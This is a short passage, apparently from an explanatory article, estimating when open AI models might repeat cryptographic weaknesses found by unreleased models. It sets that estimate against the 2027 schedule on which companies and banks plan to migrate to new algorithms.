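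The timing is especially tight for cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new algorithms in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If open models could find the same weaknesses four to seven months after the December statement, they would do so between early April and early July. The real date could be later, since the discoveries came from unreleased models, or earlier, since the companies made the discoveries some time before announcing them. On this rough schedule, even the companies that made the discoveries would finish only around the time that others could repeat them, and a small bank that began planning in December would probably finish later.
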